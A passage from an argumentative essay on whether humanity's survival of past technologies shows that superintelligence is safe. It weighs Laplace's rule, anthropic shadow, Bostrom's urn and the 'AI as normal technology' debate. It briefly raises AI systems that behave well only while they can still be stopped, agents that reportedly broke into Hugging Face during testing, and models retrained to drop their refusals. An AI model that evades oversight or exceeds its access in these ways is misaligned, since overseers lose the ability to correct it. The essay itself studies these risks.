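The argument from false alarms also assumes that the mocked predictions were wrong. In *The Doomers Were Right*, algon33 says many of them came true. Coffeehouses helped revolutionaries organise, and machines took work from textile workers. Writing made people worse at reciting long poems from memory, as Socrates had feared. In algon33's view, television and the internet have also damaged people's ability to read difficult books.

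People now laugh at these warnings because they value what they gained more than what they lost, or because they never knew what they lost. The children of a society that no longer memorises epic poetry don't miss it. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* describes how early portable cameras caused a panic about privacy that faded as people adapted. The end of the panic shows only that people stopped minding, since strangers with cameras did take away some privacy.

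This is a good correction to the second premise, but algon33 overstates it. The essay gives no measurements to support its claim about reading, and its examples are as selective as the critics'. It also makes the old predictions sound milder than they were. Many people who feared coffeehouses expected them to ruin society, not just to help some plots succeed. algon33 also concedes that the doomers were "not wholly correct" and that the inventions were worth having on balance.

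This kind of forgetting could hide a gradual loss of control, though not extinction, which nobody could get used to. If people handed more and more decisions to machines over several generations, those born late in the process might find the arrangement normal and think the people who had warned against it were as foolish as the king who tried to close the coffeehouses.

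## What surviving past technologies can show

A critic can leave the old warnings aside and argue from the technologies themselves:

1. Humanity has adopted many powerful technologies.
2. None of them has destroyed it.
3. A superintelligence would be another powerful technology.
4. It will therefore probably not destroy humanity either.

The argument depends only on how past technologies turned out, so it doesn't require deciding which warnings were false alarms. Its third premise, that a superintelligence is comparable to technologies such as the steam engine, is open to dispute. But even if the premise is true, the record of past technologies supports less than critics tend to think.

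The second premise is true only of humanity as a whole, because some groups have suffered from other groups' inventions. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) points out that European ships and weapons were a catastrophe for the peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and that better tools probably helped *Homo sapiens* to replace the Neanderthals.

### How much a clean record proves

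In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how far a run of identical outcomes should reassure us about the next one. Suppose that every new technology has the same unknown chance b of being catastrophic, and that before seeing any evidence we treat all values of b between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of n harmless technologies in a row is (1 − b)ⁿ. If we weight each value of b by that chance and take the average, the probability that the next technology is catastrophic comes to

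∫ b(1 − b)ⁿ db ÷ ∫ (1 − b)ⁿ db = 1/(n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. After 100 harmless technologies, the answer is 1/102, or about 1 per cent.

Another method is to find how large b could be before a clean record would be surprising. If (1 − b)ⁿ is 0.05, a run of n harmless cases would happen only one time in twenty. Solving for b gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the 95 per cent upper bound.

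| Harmless cases so far | Chance that the next is catastrophic (Laplace) | 95 per cent upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 26% |
| 100 | 1% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

A critic who can cite 100 harmless technologies can therefore say that the next one will probably be harmless. But a 1 per cent chance of extinction could still justify a very expensive precaution. The critic would need about 10,000 harmless cases to support Yann LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01 per cent. By the same reasoning, the chance that the next m technologies will all be harmless after n harmless ones is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so 100 harmless technologies give only about a 50 per cent chance that the next 100 will all be harmless.

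These figures assume that the cases are similar and independent. Bicycles and zip fasteners could not have ended civilisation whatever their makers did, so counting them provides no useful evidence about technologies that could. If only five of the hundred technologies had that power, Laplace's rule gives 1/7, or 14 per cent. The cases are not independent if the technologies were all harmless for the same reason. For most of history, for example, killing millions of people took a government and an army. If a new technology removes that requirement, a hundred cases that depended on it provide little more evidence than one.

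Laplace's starting point can also be too pessimistic. With no cases to count, the rule gives a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, which is implausibly high for a new kitchen appliance. A critic can reasonably start lower and end below 1 per cent, but would have to justify that starting point with something other than the record of past technologies.

### Whether survivors can trust the record

If a technology had destroyed humanity, nobody would be left to record it. Survivors will therefore always find that no past technology caused human extinction, whether they were safe or lucky. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

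Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, calculated how large the distortion could be. In their example, an enormous volcanic eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. Of 1,000 planets in this position, about 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or 9 per cent, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times that figure. The gap widens as survival becomes less likely, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical frequencies deserve no confidence for an event that would certainly kill everyone.

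Ćirković and colleagues were writing mainly about natural hazards, but they also discuss particle accelerators. Some physicists had wondered whether a high-energy collision could change empty space into a different state and destroy the Earth. Piet Hut and Martin Rees answered in 1983 that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth and the Moon with far more energy than accelerators produced for about 4.5 billion years, and both were still here. Ćirković and colleagues object that if the Earth had not survived, nobody would be here to ask about the risk.

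Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survival is evidence of safety. Someone who has drunk from an unlabelled bottle every day for a year can conclude that it doesn't contain a deadly poison, even though he wouldn't have lived to observe that it did. Thomas imagines a Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. She sees that life on Earth has lasted a very long time and infers that fatal volcanic eruptions are rare. An Earthling who knows the same facts should draw the same conclusion, since he learns nothing more about volcanoes from being the Earthling.

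To illustrate the reply, suppose that each new technology has a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying each of 1,000 civilisations, and a 5 per cent chance of destroying each of another 1,000. After 100 technologies, about 905 of the first group and 6 of the second remain. About 99 per cent of the survivors therefore belong to the safer group, so a civilisation that knows only that it has survived should conclude that it is probably one of the safer ones.

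Thomas accuses Ćirković and colleagues of neglecting this. Survivors will tend to have seen fewer eruptions than the real chance would suggest, but their survival is also evidence that the chance is low. When Thomas combines the two effects, they cancel, so the observed frequency is a fair guide to the real chance.

Defenders of the selection effect can answer that survival works like a fishing net with six-inch holes. Someone who catches only big fish in such a net learns nothing about how many small ones are in the pond. Thomas thinks this comparison is misleading, because the size of the holes usually has nothing to do with the number of small fish, whereas humanity's survival depends heavily on how dangerous its world is. He acknowledges that his argument depends on a disputed view of what people may infer from their own existence, but he still seems to have the better case. Even if he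 is right, the critic only gets back the estimate from Laplace's rule, which still rests on the same number of cases.

### Near misses

Accidents that stop short of disaster leave witnesses, so they can reveal a danger that a list of technologies we have survived might hide. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would release about 6 megatons, and 8 at most. It released 15, because one form of lithium in the bomb, which they had assumed would contribute nothing, contributed more than the other form. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

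Physicists calculated during the war that an atomic explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and they were right. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the mistake came in the later calculation, for the Castle Bravo test. Calling this luck would be fair if the two mistakes had been equally easy to make, but he supposes that only for the sake of argument. Castle Bravo does show that capable scientists can be confidently wrong about a weapon they are about to set off.

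The near misses of the Cold War are harder to interpret. Bostrom cites a 2013 estimate by Lundgren, based on a collection of such incidents, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than a 50 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy put the chance of war in the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and one in two. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think that nuclear war was always very unlikely. Each incident supports both sides to some extent, because something went wrong but something else prevented war. If there had been twenty such incidents and no war, the chance of war in each could have been anywhere from close to zero to 14 per cent.

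The selection effect makes little difference for nuclear war. The physicist David Deutsch said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that even a deliberate nuclear war would leave survivors. If humanity had a 90 per cent chance of surviving one, the correction in the volcano example would shrink from a factor of 5.5 to about 1.06. The 81 years without nuclear war since Hiroshima and Nagasaki are therefore real evidence about the risk. But if each year counts as one trial, Laplace's rule still gives a 1.2 per cent chance of nuclear war in the next year. The critic lists nuclear weapons among the technologies humanity has survived, though thousands are still ready for use.

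### Bostrom's urn and Deutsch's reply

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. They have not yet drawn a black one, and Bostrom's explanation is that "We have just been lucky."

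He supports this with an imaginary history of the atomic bomb. Suppose Leo Szilard had found that anyone could set off a nuclear chain reaction with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. He couldn't have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. Before long, any clever student could have destroyed a city. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Nobody arranged for them to be hard to produce or could have known that they were before doing the physics.

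The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests clash, and people have varied motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is well short of extinction: the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade, or something equally bad. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that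 it is false.

Deutsch argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the urn analogy overlooks how each white ball "reduces the number of black balls in the jar". A population with vaccines may be able to manage a disease that would have wiped out a medieval one. He also says that a ten-kilometre asteroid would once have wiped out humanity but would now just mean higher taxes. That is too optimistic, since the only asteroid whose orbit people have deliberately changed was about 160 metres across. Deutsch doesn't claim that his reply is a law of nature, and he accepts that the next ball could be black.

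Both views fit into one formula. If b₁ is the chance that the first draw is fatal, b₂ the chance that the second is, and so on, the probability of surviving n draws is the product

(1 − b₁) × (1 − b₂) × … × (1 − bₙ).

If every discovery is equally dangerous, the chance of surviving them all keeps falling. That chance may level off if each discovery makes later ones less dangerous. The figures below are only illustrations, but they show how much survival depends on how the danger changes from one discovery to the next.

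| Danger of each draw | Survival after 100 draws | After 300 draws | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | 5% | 0% |
| Starts at 1% and falls by 5% of its value each time | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Falls slowly: 1/102, 1/103, 1/104 and so on | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Starts at 1% and rises by 1% of its value each time | 18% | Almost 0% | 0% |

In the second row, the total danger over all time is about as much as 20 draws at the original rate. The third row shows that the danger must not only fall, as Deutsch says it does, but fall fast enough for the total to stay finite.

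A clean record of 100 draws is about 2.2 times as likely in the second row as in the first. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now give the second a probability of about 69 per cent. The record therefore slightly favours Deutsch's picture over an urn with a constant 1 per cent danger. It can't distinguish his picture from one in which the danger was almost nil until 1945 and then began to rise, because both would probably have produced the same clean record.

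### Whether protection comes in time

Bostrom and Deutsch disagree less about the order of discoveries than about the likely outcome. Bostrom wants protective technologies to come before the dangers they guard against, or at least soon after them. He admits that this makes little sense if the colour of every ball is a complete surprise, so he suggests imagining balls whose texture gives some clue to their colour. When an interviewer asked about experiments that make viruses more dangerous, Deutsch said that it might be reasonable to learn how to make laboratories more secure first, which he called a problem of scheduling. He accepted that a pause could be reasonable in principle, but doubted that stopping every laboratory would be necessary.

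Some optimists go further and conclude from Deutsch's picture that faster progress can be safer. The essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that drawing slowly gives people less chance of finding an antidote in time. One reader answered that discovering an antidote is different from having it in place. A dangerous technology may need only one user in one place to cause harm, while a protection may have to work everywhere and all the time. If scientists discovered a deadly virus and its vaccine on the same morning, the virus could still spread before factories had made many doses.

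The essayist replied that cost matters, so a virus that costs $5 per infection might call for a vaccine at $1 a dose. If "antidote" means a protection cheap and powerful enough to cancel a danger that arrives with it, then drawing the two together is safe by definition. The practical question is whether such protections exist and whether people can find them in time.

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for simple instructions that a small group could cheaply follow to cause a catastrophe. Whether a recipe is ruinous can depend on what defences people already have, such as immunity to a disease or a missile shield built before the missiles. But Nielsen suspects that no defence could stop some recipes. His deliberately far-fetched example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface. The only protection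 would be not to develop the physics behind it.

Nielsen also quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that humanity seems to have "a congenital ability to come through". This summarizes the argument from survival, but von Neumann offered it as the most hopeful answer available. He had just explained that people used to absorb the effects of new technology by spreading into a larger area, which was no longer possible once those effects covered the whole Earth.

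### AI as protection against other dangers

If beneficial technologies can remove the dangers of destructive ones, superintelligence might be the most useful technology of all. An essay from Human Progress claims that an AI powerful enough to wipe out humanity would probably also be a "panacea" for discovering and preventing other existential threats, such as asteroids, exploding stars and the expansion of the sun. It argues that stagnation is more likely than progress to lead to extinction.

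The natural dangers on that list give little reason to hurry. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If survival counts as evidence, as Thomas argues, the 3/n bound puts the chance of natural extinction below about 0.15 per cent per century. The sun will not become a threat for hundreds of millions of years.

Dangers that people create are more urgent, and AI might well help with them by designing vaccines, spotting outbreaks early or finding weaknesses in computer systems before attackers do. The same abilities could also make these dangers worse. Nielsen expects a superintelligence to speed up all of science, including the discovery of recipes for ruin. He also thinks that even a perfectly obedient system would be dangerous in the hands of a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to obtain weapons capable of killing nearly everyone. So AI could give people more technologies,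 both beneficial and destructive, and the protective uses would still have to arrive before the destructive ones.

The hoped-for protection also depends on the superintelligence being safe, so it can't be a reason to believe that it is. A drug that would cure ten diseases may still be poisonous. What the benefits can do is make some risk worth taking. Suppose other dangers have a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity over the next century, and a safe superintelligence would halve it. If the superintelligence itself has a chance a of destroying humanity, building it lowers the total risk only if

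a + (1 − a) × 5% < 10%,

which means that a must be below about 5.3 per cent. The median estimates from the last two surveys of AI researchers, 5 and 10 per cent, fall on either side of that line.

Developers can usually delay building a superintelligence, rather than build it now or never. On the same figures, and if the other dangers are spread evenly over the century, a ten-year delay would add about half a percentage point to the risk from those dangers. The delay would lower the total risk if researchers used the time to reduce a by more than that.

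## Whether superintelligence is like earlier technologies

An 80-year-old who runs marathons belongs to two groups with very different death rates. An insurer who uses the death rate for 80-year-olds will expect him to die sooner than an insurer who uses the rate for marathon runners, though both calculate correctly. A reference class is the set of past cases to which someone compares a new case. Almost anything belongs to many reference classes, and each may suggest a different outcome, so choosing one requires a reason. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

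The argument from history puts superintelligence in the class of inventions. That is reassuring only if superintelligence would share the features that made earlier inventions safe, or at least survivable. Four seem to have mattered most:

- People operated the technology.
- Its failures were mostly local, and engineers could correct them.
- It spread slowly enough for laws and habits to adapt.
- It still needed human labour and judgement.

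### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in detail that AI is like earlier technologies. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that this takes neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

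Much of the case for treating superintelligence like earlier technologies depends on separating what AI can do from what people do with it. After a new language model is invented, someone still has to develop products that use it, such as a program that checks contracts. Law firms then have to adopt the program and change how they work. Each stage can only happen so fast, so rapid progress in the models need not bring rapid change in society.

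Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and don't put probabilities on it. They call superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent, but they do imagine AI far more advanced than today's. They say they don't know what would come after that, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have predicted computers. Critics therefore can't cite them as showing that the risk is negligible. Someone could agree that AI will probably be a normal technology and still put the chance of disaster at 5 per cent, because a median forecast leaves room for much worse outcomes.

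### How fast AI spreads

Electricity is Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric motors did little for productivity, because factory owners first had to rearrange whole factories around production lines. Bhide (2024), in *AI More Gradual and Diffuse Than Sudden and Transformational*, similarly says that technologies from steam engines to mRNA vaccines evolved through a long process with many participants.

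AI has also spread slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as estimating who will commit another crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A more complex tool that hospitals used to detect sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of the clues it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which can't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the disease.

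The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users, not the most cautious, will set the pace of adoption. One study found that 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for a hospital to approve it. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. These figures count occasional and constant users alike, so they don't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

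The AI Futures Project has a better argument, which is that its scenario for losing control of AI depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as the model is ready, even if most factories don't adopt it for twenty years.

The economic evidence available in May 2026 supported the view that adoption would be slow. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted the essay's account of the labour market. American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment was rising even in some jobs that had looked easy to automate. He was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their newsletter, also named *AI as Normal Technology*, and acknowledged that an attacker doesn't have to wait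 for organisations to adopt anything. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability.

A system acting on its own wouldn't have to wait for deployment either. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested. That counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's original view that the risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it.

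They also argue that the outside world limits how fast AI can learn. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, surpassed every human chess player after playing itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because they had to learn on real roads, where an error can kill someone. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so slow learning must be a weakness of present AI. The comparison is a little unfair, since a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how the world works, but it shows that twenty years isn't the minimum. A better learner would still have to wait for some things, such as the results of a drug trial.

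The two sides disagree most about whether AI will start to improve itself. The AI Futures Project expects this within two to ten years. Narayanan (2026) said in a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the normal-technology view is correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, though he isn't very worried about AI that improves itself. Interconnects' *Thoughts on The Curve* predicts that progress will slow as AI systems become more complicated. The history of electricity can't settle this disagreement, because dynamos did not design their own improvements.

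### Whether people would stay in control

Narayanan and Kapoor think safety depends more on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, than on intelligence. They want people to keep that power without first having to solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI system goals that match its makers' intentions. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay, they would rather prevent accidents and misuse with established engineering methods.

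Banks already protect themselves in roughly this way. They require a second signature on large payments, let each clerk open only certain accounts, and have auditors check the books, so they don't need every clerk to be honest. A bank could likewise let an AI system prepare payments but not make them.

The bank's precautions work partly because its auditors are about as clever as its clerks. A superintelligence would by definition be much better than its overseers at finding gaps in such precautions, which is a good reason to doubt that control without alignment would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that intelligence gives such a large advantage. According to the Austin ML Journal Club, they predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than people at forecasting world events or at mass persuasion.

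The prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reported that AI had out-argued debating champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money. Persuading someone to donate is still very different from persuading a government to give up control of its army.

A more basic objection is that a system that pursues goals is not a tool, because it chooses its own steps, including some that nobody expected. If it also does the thinking that people used to do, there may be nobody who can tell whether those steps are sensible. A critic can reply that nobody has to build such a system, since a very intelligent AI could answer questions without taking any action. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) expects people to build goal-pursuing systems anyway,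 because assistants, trading programs and military robots are more useful and profitable when they can act for themselves.

Even some older technologies didn't leave people fully in charge. Nielsen mentions Dead Hand, a system the Soviet Union designed to launch its nuclear missiles automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders.

### When AI goes wrong

Both sides cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when American markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes, partly because of automated trading. Nielsen takes it as evidence of how readily people hand decisions to machines. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that regulators then introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. The crash was sudden and large, but people survived it, studied it and made a repeat less likely.

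AI failures are less local than a boiler explosion, because millions of people may be using copies of the same faulty model. They can also be easier to repair, since a company can correct all the copies at once when people notice the fault, whereas boilers had to be repaired one by one. Berkman Klein Center's *Towards Science AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a February 2026 proposal by Narayanan, Kapoor and others for finding some faults earlier, in which developers would measure an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy.

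Such a test would reveal little about a system that behaved well only while people could still stop it. Boilers and share-trading programs never posed that problem. If superintelligence would, the history of correcting failures in earlier technologies is much less reassuring.

### Whether human work stays necessary

Steam engines replaced muscle, but people still had to build them, fuel them and decide what to use them for. This gave ordinary people some protection, since an employer or dictator who needs thousands of workers or soldiers has to keep most of them willing to cooperate.

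Narayanan and Kapoor expect human workers to remain necessary. When a machine takes over a task, the task becomes cheap, and people move to work that machines can't yet do. More and more of that work would be directing and checking AI. They conclude that the goal of automating every valuable task will keep moving away, because automation changes which tasks are valuable.

Past workers could move from physical to mental work because machines did so little mental work. A superintelligence would, by definition, do nearly all of it better than people. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* asks how a system that thinks with roughly a human's generality could be called normal. Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance applies to systems that still leave people something to do, which matters more than whether the word "normal" fits.

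Present systems still leave people some work. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, noticed that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. They still saw the experiment as part of the growing evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

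Research remains harder for agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor call this early evidence that agents "can't yet" do such research. Two projects are a very small sample, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right to say "yet", because nothing in the result suggests that human judgement will always be necessary.

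### The danger of an obedient machine

So far the argument has been about whether people would keep control of a superintelligence. Nielsen thinks that too much attention to this question leads people to dismiss existential risk just because they find a runaway machine hard to believe in. In his view, the basic problem is the power that a superintelligence provides, whoever uses it.

In Nielsen's example, a member of a cult like Aum Shinrikyo asks a superintelligence to design a virus that would kill most of humanity. The system's makers could train it to refuse, but armies will want systems without such limits, and so will people who think an AI should tell the truth about everything. Anyone who can copy a model can also remove its limits. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available model to give much more help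 to someone trying to make a pandemic virus.

Nielsen doesn't think companies can easily separate the dangerous knowledge from the rest. Quantum mechanics helped produce modern medicine and electronics, but also nuclear weapons. He fears that alignment research may even increase the risk, because well-behaved AI sells better and the revenue speeds up the race to build more powerful systems.

If Nielsen is right, AI can be a tool and still be unsafe, because the cultist in the example is operating the machine exactly as he intends. The best reply, as Nielsen says, is that governments can control laboratory equipment, screen orders for genetic material and watch dangerous groups. People have usually dealt with new dangers as they appeared. Nielsen agrees that this has worked for thousands of inventions, but he doubts that it will work if dangerous abilities arrive faster than institutions can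 adapt.

Kapoor and Narayanan agree with part of Nielsen's diagnosis. They think AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, so attempts to restrict its spread will probably fail. They want governments to invest in resilience, meaning defences spread across society. Nielsen also wants stronger defences outside the AI companies. The two sides disagree about whether these defences would be ready in time and whether a cheap way to kill most of humanity exists, though Nielsen admits that nobody knows of one.

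### Rival comparisons

Inventions are only one class to which superintelligence might belong. The table lists some others, what usually happened in each, and what would have to be true for the comparison to fit.

| Superintelligence is like | What usually happened | The comparison fits if |
|---|---|---|
| An invention such as the electric motor | Large benefits, and harms that people mostly corrected | People decide what it does |
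| Writing or print | Deep social change | It mainly passes on what people already know |
| A more capable species or society | The less capable lost land, numbers or independence | It has its own goals and needs the same resources |
| The engine that replaced the horse | Horses lost their jobs, and then most of their numbers | It makes human work worthless and people have no other hold on resources |
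| Earlier promises of a transformed world | Much less than people expected | The forecasters have no better evidence than earlier ones had |

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares such models with writing, print and film. The comparison suits current language models well because they learn from what people have written, but it doesn't suit a system that makes discoveries of its own. The essay itself distinguishes the models from hypothetical superintelligent agents.

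People who fear a takeover prefer to compare superintelligence to a more intelligent species. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but people decide how much forest chimpanzees keep. Nielsen adds that colonial powers often destroyed other societies out of indifference, because those societies were in the way. One obvious weakness of the species comparison is that chimpanzees didn't design human beings, choose what humans learned or test them first. Whether this makes people safer than chimpanzees depends on how well developers can shape an AI system's goals.

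Engines replaced horses without having goals or any ill will toward them. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960, because their owners no longer had a reason to breed them. People are in a somewhat different position, since they own property, vote and decide for themselves whether to have children. Those advantages would protect them only while courts and governments remained accountable to them, so it still matters who would be in control.

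In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, the essayist Freddie deBoer compares forecasts about AI with repeated past predictions that the world was about to be transformed. He mentions a Xhosa girl in southern Africa who promised that killing the cattle would drive out the British, and whose followers starved. He also cites the Human Genome Project, which some futurists thought would lead to an end to death. He says that people who expect AI to change everything can only claim to be cleverer than everyone who made that mistake before.

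They can also point to evidence, such as what present models do. Experts have also made the opposite mistake of underestimating a technology. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy told President Truman the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he spoke "as an expert in explosives".

Anyone who chooses a row of the table has to defend the claim in its last column about what superintelligence would be like. A critic who classes superintelligence with inventions must argue that people would decide what it does, and therefore that it would lack either the means or a reason to override them. That may be true, but it is a direct objection to the argument for concern, and the historical comparison was supposed to make such an objection unnecessary.

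Refusing to choose doesn't make the problem go away. Suppose that inventions suggest a 1 per cent chance of disaster and the arrival of a more capable species suggests 50 per cent. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that superintelligence belongs with inventions, and otherwise puts it with species, should estimate

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%.

Most of that estimate comes from the comparison this person thinks is probably wrong. To get the estimate below 1.5 per cent, they would have to be about 99 per cent sure that inventions are the right comparison.

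### Whether we live at an ordinary time

In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, deBoer considers how likely it is that anyone alive today will see a turning point in history, instead of comparing technologies. He supposes that humanity will last 300,000 years in all. A life of 100 years is only 0.033 per cent of that (he mistakenly gives 0.33 per cent), so he thinks we should assume that our own time isn't special unless we have extraordinary evidence. He adds that we should be especially suspicious of claims that it is, because everyone is tempted to think their own time matters most.

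In *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander pointed out the slip, though his main objection is that the argument counts years. Counting years is right for asteroids, which are as likely to hit in one century as in another. To estimate the chance that the greatest playwright in history is alive now, it would be better to count people, and about 7 per cent of everyone who has ever lived is alive today. New weapons and inventions depend on technical progress, and Alexander roughly estimates that 15 per cent of all such progress has happened in deBoer's lifetime.

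Alexander then considers changes as large as the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution. There have been two, so a lifetime with 15 per cent of all progress should contain 0.3 of them on average (2 × 0.15). He therefore starts with about a 30 per cent chance of such a change in one lifetime. Humanity survived both earlier revolutions, so this isn't the chance of catastrophe. He tentatively puts the chance of the world ending at 7 per cent, but admits that he doesn't know how to calculate it.

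DeBoer's *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe* answers that progress has slowed since about 1970. An American from 1910 would have been astonished by the electric light, cars and antibiotics of 1960, while someone from 1960 would have found better versions of familiar things in 2010. Infant mortality in the United States fell from about 15 per cent in the 1910s to 2.6 per cent in 1960, and then to 0.6 per cent by 2010.

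This is a fair objection to anyone who claims that progress will accelerate forever, but it weakens deBoer's own argument. If daily life changed more between 1870 and 1970 than ever before, then hundreds of millions of people did live at an extraordinary time. Someone in 1880 who applied his principle would have wrongly concluded that they did not.

The choice between years, people and progress is another reference-class problem. One of Astral Codex Ten's readers quotes the physicist Sean Carroll, who complains that such arguments give wildly different answers depending on which group you think you belong to. A rule from the physicist Richard Gott, which Noah explains in *The Historical Humility Edition*, has the same problem. The rule is to expect a thing to last about as long again as it already has. It predicts hundreds of thousands more years for the human species, but about 81 more for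 the period since people first used nuclear weapons.

Finally, Alexander argues that a starting estimate should give way to evidence. One of deBoer's readers makes the same point with an example. Very few flights crash, but a passenger who has just watched a wing fall off should stop judging the risk by the average flight.

### Who has to argue for an exception

If all you know is that a company has a powerful new technology, the historical record still makes 1 per cent or less a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that the technology will destroy humanity. Anyone who says that this technology is an exception should have to explain why.

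The novelty of superintelligence doesn't explain why it would be unlike earlier technologies. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, expects that within two years there could be a class of technology that "has never existed before", but the telephone was also new when it was invented. If superintelligence is different, it must be because it lacks something that made earlier technologies safe, such as the need for human operators or the chance to correct a failure before it spread.

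Bayes' rule gives some idea of how strong the explanation must be. To raise an estimate of the risk from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, a listener needs evidence that is 11 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Raising it to 95 per cent takes evidence that is nearly 1,900 times as likely. So near-certainty of extinction requires the extraordinary evidence that deBoer asks for, but a modest estimate of the risk doesn't.

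Once someone has given a reason for treating superintelligence as an exception, critics have to answer that reason. If the reason is that earlier inventions couldn't make plans of their own, listing more such inventions doesn't answer it.

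## Whether the concern is opposition to technology

Someone who calls superintelligence an exception may simply dislike technology and have found a respectable reason to say so. Critics who suspect this use several terms with different meanings. Romanticism was a movement in art and thought, not a plan to stop machines. Luddism was the machine-breaking campaign of the 1810s. Neo-Luddism, a name some activists adopted around 1990, is the view that modern technology as a whole damages freedom, communities or nature, and that people should give up much of it. Technophobia is a fear or dislike of technology that need not involve any theory or politics.

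### What the Luddites wanted

The stocking frame, a knitting machine, was more than 200 years old when workers in Nottinghamshire began smashing them in 1811. They earned their living on these machines and objected to what some employers did with them, such as paying less than the customary rate, hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship and selling shoddy stockings cut from wide pieces of cloth. They often spared the frames of employers who paid properly. In Yorkshire the croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy shears, did object to the machines themselves, because a shearing frame could replace several of them.

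Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* puts the number of active Luddites in the low thousands, when up to a million people worked in textiles. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Lord Byron, the Romantic poet, opposed the new law in his first speech to the House of Lords in 1812. He argued that "nothing but absolute want" could have driven honest workers to violence, and later wrote a poem in their honour. His support is one reason people confuse Luddites with Romantics, but in the speech he was defending hungry families, not an unspoiled countryside.

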